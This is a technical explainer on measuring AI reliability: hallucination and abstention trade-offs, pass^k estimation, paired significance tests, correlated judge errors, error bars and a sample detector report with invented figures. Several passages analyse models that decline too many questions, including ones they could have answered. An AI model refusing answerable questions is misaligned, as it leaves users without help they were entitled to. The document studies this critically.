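| GPT-5-mini | 49.7% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5 | 10.1% | 8.2% |

GPT-oss-20B declined more than half the questions and still described the wrong thing in half of the answers it gave. GPT-5 was almost as reliable as GPT-5-mini while declining a fifth as many questions, presumably because it had more knowledge to draw on. The software that sorted the responses matched human judgement only 79% of the time, but the gaps between these models are too large for its errors alone to explain. Robertson and colleagues warn that too much abstention makes a model less useful, and suggest that a model that declines should at least tell the user where to find the answer.

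### Caution where mistakes are expensive

Legal work shows why someone might want a cautious model. By June 2026, according to Voss, a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases involving citations that AI had invented. In one case, a court ordered sanctions of more than $110,000 over 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations. A lawyer whose model answers "I don't know" loses a few minutes and can search a legal database instead.

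Jackson and colleagues make a similar argument for models that can use tools. A model with low accuracy can pass a question to a search engine if it detects that it can't answer reliably. Their example is Claude 4.5 Haiku, which has an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. But those figures imply about 22 wrong answers and 16 right ones per 100 questions. Haiku would correctly leave most questions to the search engine, but more than half of its own answers would be wrong.

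If a right answer scores 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*, then over 100 questions the invented knowledgeable model scores 80 − 10*L* and the cautious one 20 − 8*L*. The cautious model scores higher only when *L* is above 30, where both scores are far below zero and the user would do better with neither model. The cautious model is therefore not the best choice at any value of *L*, despite its hallucination rate of 10%.

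Gemini 4 Carbon is a much better example of caution. On the estimates above, it becomes more valuable than Fable 5.2 once *L* exceeds a threshold between 1.2 and 3.5, depending on Gemini's exact accuracy. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, Fable's value is about −29 and Gemini's is between 24 and 53. A hospital or law firm might therefore choose Gemini, while a company that wants ideas to check later might choose Fable. Fable might abstain more if the question stated how harmful errors are, as in the experiments by Kalai and colleagues, so its disadvantage could shrink.

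The strongest argument against caution is that abstaining can be harmful. If a patient asks whether two medicines are safe to combine and the model declines to answer, the patient may ask a pharmacist or may take both anyway. A model that declines questions it could have answered correctly makes its users worse off.

### Asking again without the option to abstain

The most direct way to tell judgement from blanket refusal is to ask the model the declined questions again and require a best guess. If it gets few of them right, it was right to decline. The SimpleQA results of Kalai and colleagues allow a rough version of this test. When told never to abstain, GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more questions per 100. Only about 9% of these extra answers were right, assuming its accuracy on the questions it had already answered did not change. Its abstentions were therefore well judged, since they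 avoided about nine or ten wrong answers for every right answer lost.

A developer could also ask for a confidence level with every answer and check whether the confident answers are more often right. In a benchmark for models that choose among fixed options, Artificial Analysis (2026) now scores each question from 0 to 100. Right answers get more than 50 and wrong ones less, and the model's confidence determines where the score falls within each half. The benchmark also words its "I don't know" option in ten ways, while the Arctic study used only one, so its result depends less on how a model responds to a particular phrase.

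These tests need to separate refusals due to ignorance from those made for safety reasons. A model may know the answer to a biology question but decline because a filter blocked the question, so the refusal doesn't show how well the model judges its own knowledge. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, another testing company, dealt with this by publishing two sets of scores for Claude Fable 5. One included the answers from the model that took over after a refusal, and the other counted every refusal as a failure.

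## How much testing a reliability figure needs

Every rate in a detector's report is an estimate from a limited test. A developer with money for more testing can pay people to label more claims or run the detector again on claims that already have labels. El Filali and Bedar favour repeated runs because an average can hide intermittent failures. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) takes the other approach, publishing an average with a correctly calculated margin of error. To choose between these approaches, a developer needs to know how far a figure for repeated success can be trusted and how much information each extra run adds.

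### Two estimates of pass^8 from ten trials

Suppose an agent completes a task in eight of ten trials, and the developer wants pass^8, the chance that eight trials all succeed. The counting estimator from the section on repeated tests gives 1/45, or 2.2%, because only one of the 45 possible sets of eight trials contains no failure. Raising the observed success rate of 0.8 to the eighth power gives 17%.

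Taking the power assumes that the agent's true success rate is exactly the 80% seen in the test. If the true rate really is 80%, the correct answer is 17%, but ten trials won't always produce eight successes:

| Successes in ten trials | Chance of this result | Estimate by counting | Estimate by taking the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 27% | 20% | 43% |
| 8 | 30% | 2.2% | 17% |
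| 7 or fewer | 32% | 0% | 6% or less |
| **Average over all results** | | **17%** | **29%** |

Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power gives an estimate that is too high on average. Counting the share of the 45 possible sets of eight trials in which all eight succeeded is right on average. If the trials are independent and equally likely to succeed, any eight of the ten have the same chance of all succeeding as eight new ones, so the average over all 45 sets has no bias. *Leak@k* (2025) proves the equivalent result for pass@k. Counting still gives a poor estimate for any single task, so it is useful only when averaged over many tasks, where the errors can cancel. Both methods assume that the trials are independent and equally likely to succeed, which would no longer hold if the model were updated halfway through the test.

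Counting always gives zero when a task has fewer than *k* successes. Li and colleagues took the power in Thinkingbox instead, because scores of zero don't distinguish models on hard tasks. Choosing a *k* well below the number of trials is simpler. For pass^3, the same eight successes in ten give 47% by counting and 51% by taking the power.

### How the pass mark changes a ranking

The pass^k score also depends on what counts as a success. In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (April 2026) ran 14 models three times each on office tasks and simulated consultations. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1 and counted 0.75 or higher as a pass. They then recalculated the pass^3 ranking with other pass marks and compared each new ranking with the original using Kendall's correlation, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.

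| Pass mark | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correlation with the ranking at 0.75** | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

Fourteen models make 91 pairs. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.93 means that about three pairs swap places, and 0.74 means that about 12 do. The average score needs no pass mark. The ranking based on it also changed less when the team varied the relative weight of finishing the task and recovering from errors. Its correlation never fell below 0.93, while the correlation for the pass^3 ranking fell to 0.78. Under pass^3, a small change in scoring can push an attempt across the pass mark, and one failed attempt in three is enough to fail the task.

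The best model also depends on the measure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the highest average score, 81.4% against 80.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, but Opus leads on pass^3 with 70.4% against 67.8%. That lead is five tasks out of 199. Even if Opus was more consistent on those five tasks and Sonnet on none, five differences in the same direction would arise by chance 6% of the time between equally reliable models. The test therefore doesn't establish that Opus is more reliable.

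Some differences in consistency were much larger. When Ye and colleagues caused up to 60% of tool calls to fail or stall, pass@3 barely changed but pass^3 dropped by as much as 24 points. On the office tasks, the gap between pass@3 and pass^3 was 10 points for Opus 4.6 and 16 for the newer Opus 4.8, although Opus 4.8 scored higher on both.

### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

A developer often wants to know whether a change has made a system more reliable. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues tested this in April 2026 on agents that operate a desktop computer (*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*). One strong agent completed 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs but only 36% in all ten. To compare two settings, the team ran each task three times in each setting and used two paired tests. These tests compare results task by task, so differences in difficulty between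 tasks don't obscure the effect of the change.

McNemar's test looks only at whether the agent passes a task every time. Let *b* be the number of tasks that reach this standard only after the change, and *c* the number that reach it only before. The test computes

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

A χ² value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If 30 tasks improve and 15 get worse, χ² is 5.0. If 60 improve and 45 get worse, the net gain is again 15 tasks, but χ² is only 2.1, because a net gain of 15 is more likely to occur by chance when more tasks change in both directions.

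The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses the number of successes on each task. It subtracts the old count from the new one, discards tasks with no difference, and ranks the rest by the size of the difference. It then checks whether the ranks of the improvements add up to more than chance would produce. A task that goes from one success in three to two counts here, but McNemar's test ignores it. Two changes to the agent built on Kimi K2.5 had opposite results:

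| Change | Average success rate | pass^3 | McNemar | Wilcoxon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer task instructions | 50.8% → 55.5% | 35.7% → 38.2% | Not significant | Significant |
| A plan drawn from earlier runs | 55.5% → 56.7% | 38.2% → 43.5% | Significant | Not significant |

Clearer instructions produced more successes without making many more tasks dependable. The plan made more tasks dependable but raised the average by only 1.2 points, so a developer who looked only at the average might have dropped it. This is the study's best argument for repeating trials, but it isn't strong. The study's four tables contain 24 comparisons with two tests each, so about two results would be significant by chance even if no change had any effect. Kimi's gain also shrank and was no longer significant after another round of refining the plan.

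### What a majority vote can fix

If a detector's errors are independent between runs, taking the majority of five verdicts raises recall from 90% to 99% and lowers a 10% false-positive rate to just under 1%. If the detector misses the same claims every time, voting does not improve recall.

Language models used as judges seem closer to the second case. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters judge ten times whether an answer agreed with a reference. They measured the correlation ρ between repeated verdicts on the same item, separately for right and wrong answers. A ρ of 0 means that the repeated errors are independent, and a ρ of 1 means that the verdict never changes. The amount of independent evidence in *N* verdicts is then

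*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × ρ)

On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between verdicts, ρ, was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten verdicts were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Repeated verdicts are never worth more than 1/ρ independent ones, so at ρ = 0.5 even a thousand runs are worth less than two. Under the same statistical model, taking the majority of five verdicts would raise the handbook detector's recall from 90% to only 91.6%.

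Low correlation doesn't guarantee that voting helps either. The cardiology detector's catches were nearly independent between runs, but each run caught only 36% of the 59 confirmed hallucinations. Only 16 were caught by at least two of the three runs, so a majority vote would have cut recall to 27%. A majority vote returns the more common verdict, which was wrong for most of these hallucinations.

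Asking several models does not always solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the models that failed a question usually chose the same wrong option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that shared errors are more common among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Judges also share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that when Jev, the probability-based judge discussed earlier, was confidently wrong, other language models gave the same answer in 96% of verdicts, against an expected 50%.

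### Failures that recur on every attempt

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) shows that repeating trials can add little when failures are systematic. The benchmark gives agents 97 quality-control projects from industry. An agent has to check, for example, that a production process is stable before calculating how well it meets its specifications. In 18 of the tasks, a check fails and the agent should switch to a different analysis.

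Eight of the 13 agents failed all 18 tasks on all three attempts, and no agent got more than two tasks right every time. On the first attempt, agents went ahead with the invalid calculation in 216 of 234 cases. Twenty more attempts would mostly have produced the same failure. Changing the instructions had a much larger effect on some agents. Telling GPT-6 Astra that a justified early stop counted as finishing the job raised its correct decisions to stop or change course from 23% to 79%, but lowered its correct decisions to continue from 82% to 67%.

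Repeated runs also repeat any fault in the scoring. DMAIC-Bench records an error whenever an agent runs a forbidden calculation, even if the agent's final report doesn't rely on it. Experts reviewed 32 such failures. In 17, the report contained a forbidden conclusion or recommended an action the evidence ruled out. In the other 15, the report left out the invalid figure or used an alternative the experts accepted. Similarly, a handbook claim with the wrong human label will be scored incorrectly in all five runs.

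### How many claims an error bar needs

If a detector's true false-positive rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no false flags on 300 sound claims would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A developer who sees none can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. In general, when there are no false flags, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of sound claims. Showing that a detector meets the target of 0.27% per claim, which would keep false flags out of 95% of answers, therefore takes about 1,100 sound claims with no false flags.

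By the same calculation, if a detector gives a claim the same verdict in five runs, the chance of a different verdict next time could still be as high as 45%. Peng and colleagues give a similar example, in which 20 correct decisions out of 20 show only that the true rate is at least 86%.

When a test does contain errors, a developer can use the Wilson interval. For an observed rate *p* among *n* claims, its two ends are

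(*np* + *z*²/2 ± *z* × √(*np*(1 − *p*) + *z*²/4)) / (*n* + *z*²)

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found in simulations that the usual textbook interval is often too narrow for small samples and rates near 100%, and that Wilson's is more accurate. The original handbook detector caught 45 of 50 false claims, so the interval for its recall runs from 79% to 96%. It flagged 95 of 950 sound claims, which gives 8.3% to 12.1% for the false-positive rate. A test of 1,000 claims sounds large, but its estimate of recall rests on only 50 of them.

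These formulas treat the claims as independent, but false flags often cluster within answers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes the usual correction, which divides the number of items by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the number of items per group and ρ is the correlation between items within a group. With 20 claims per answer and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 claims carry as much information as about 345 independent ones. With the same clustering, the upper limit on the false-positive rate after 300 sound claims with no false flags rises from 1% to about 3%.

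The true correlation may be higher. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individuals, had 20 observations per prompt and measured a correlation of 0.258, which made its 2,400 observations equivalent to 407 independent ones. The effective sample size can also depend on what is being estimated. In *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent ones for estimating the median and about 621 for the 95th percentile. For the handbook assistant, grouping matters much more for the false-positive rate than for recall, because each answer has 19 sound claims and an average of one false claim.

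A developer can avoid guessing the correlation by resampling whole answers. A computer draws 50 answers at random from the 50 in the test, allowing repeats, and recalculates the rate. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the resulting rates form the interval. The method needs a fair number of answers. Peng and colleagues found that with 12 to 15 groups, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 91–92% of the time.

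### More claims or more runs

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, separate the two sources of uncertainty in an average. With *N* items and *R* runs of each,

variance of the average = (*B* + *W*/*R*) / *N*

*B* is the variance in success rates between items, and *W* is the average variance between runs of the same item. More runs per item reduce only the error from *W*, while more items reduce the error from both. The team ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the error bar by 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. The gain is small because about 80% of problems had the same result in all five runs. These runs used a fairly low temperature, so repetition might help more at higher temperatures.

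Treating all 495 runs of a model as independent would have made the error bar about half as wide as it should be for predicting performance on new problems. With correct error bars, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking were too close to tell apart.

When new items are inexpensive, adding them is better than repeating trials on the same items. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compared ways to use the same number of model calls. Making every call three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using new items first and then new wordings of the prompt. Kim and colleagues found that new wordings can also change a hallucination detector's false-positive rate, which repeating one prompt would not reveal, however many times it was run. Results can also vary by user. In *AgentWorld*, Agarwal, Das and colleagues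 (2026) report that one agent always completed a task for some simulated personalities but only half the time for another, though the experiment had only 19 runs in all.

For a claim-level detector, however, new items are expensive because people have to label them, and another run is cheap because it reuses the labels. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of runs that gives the narrowest error bar for a fixed budget:

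*R* = √((*W*/*B*) × (cost of a new item / cost of a run))

Suppose that labelling a claim costs €2, a run costs €0.02 per claim, and repeated results have a correlation of 0.8, which makes *W*/*B* equal to 0.25. The best number of runs is then √(0.25 × 100), or 5. A budget of €2,100 covers either 1,000 claims with five runs each or about 1,040 claims with one run each. If we ignore how claims are grouped into answers, the error bar is about 7% narrower with five runs, which also show which verdicts change from run to run.

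If the correlation is unknown, Zhou and colleagues recommend a small pilot of two or three runs, then using the rest of the budget on new problems. In their data, that many runs was enough to estimate how much further repetition could help. Not every item needs the same number of runs. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for dividing a fixed budget between trying new tasks and repeating selected ones. On a coding benchmark, its median error bar was 30.6% narrower than with uniform random sampling for the same 1,100 outputs.

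### A sample report for the company-documents detector

All figures in this sample are invented. It describes the version of the handbook assistant's detector that can return "no verdict".

A fixed splitter divided the 50 test answers into 1,000 claims. People who know the company labelled every claim as true or false, including those the detector left undecided. The developer fixed the prompt and threshold before the test and ran the same version of the detector five times in November 2026. Results are from the first run unless marked otherwise in the table. The 95% intervals use Wilson's formula and assume a correlation of 0.1 between claims in the same answer, except where answers contain an average of one relevant claim or fewer.

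| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Prevalence of false claims** | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 3–8% |
| **Coverage, all claims** | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 75–84% |
| **Coverage, false claims** | 30 of 50 (60%) | 46–72% |
| **Precision** | 28 of 36 flags (78%) | 62–88% |
| **Recall over all false claims** | 28 of 50 (56%) | 42–69% |
| **False-positive rate over all sound claims** | 8 of 950 (0.8%) | 0.3–2.5% |
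| **False alarms per answer** | 0.16 | 0.05–0.48 |
| **Answers with at least one false alarm** | 6 of 50 (12%) | 6–24% |
| **Claims whose verdict changed over five runs** | 60 of 1,000 (6%) | 4–9% |
| **False claims flagged in all five runs** | 24 of 50 (48%) | 35–61% |

According to this table, the detector rarely raises a false alarm but may miss more than half of the false claims. Halving the width of the interval for recall would take about 200 false claims, or 4,000 labelled claims at this prevalence. Running the detector another five times would barely narrow it, because only 6% of verdicts changed between runs and most of the uncertainty comes from which false claims happened to be in the test.
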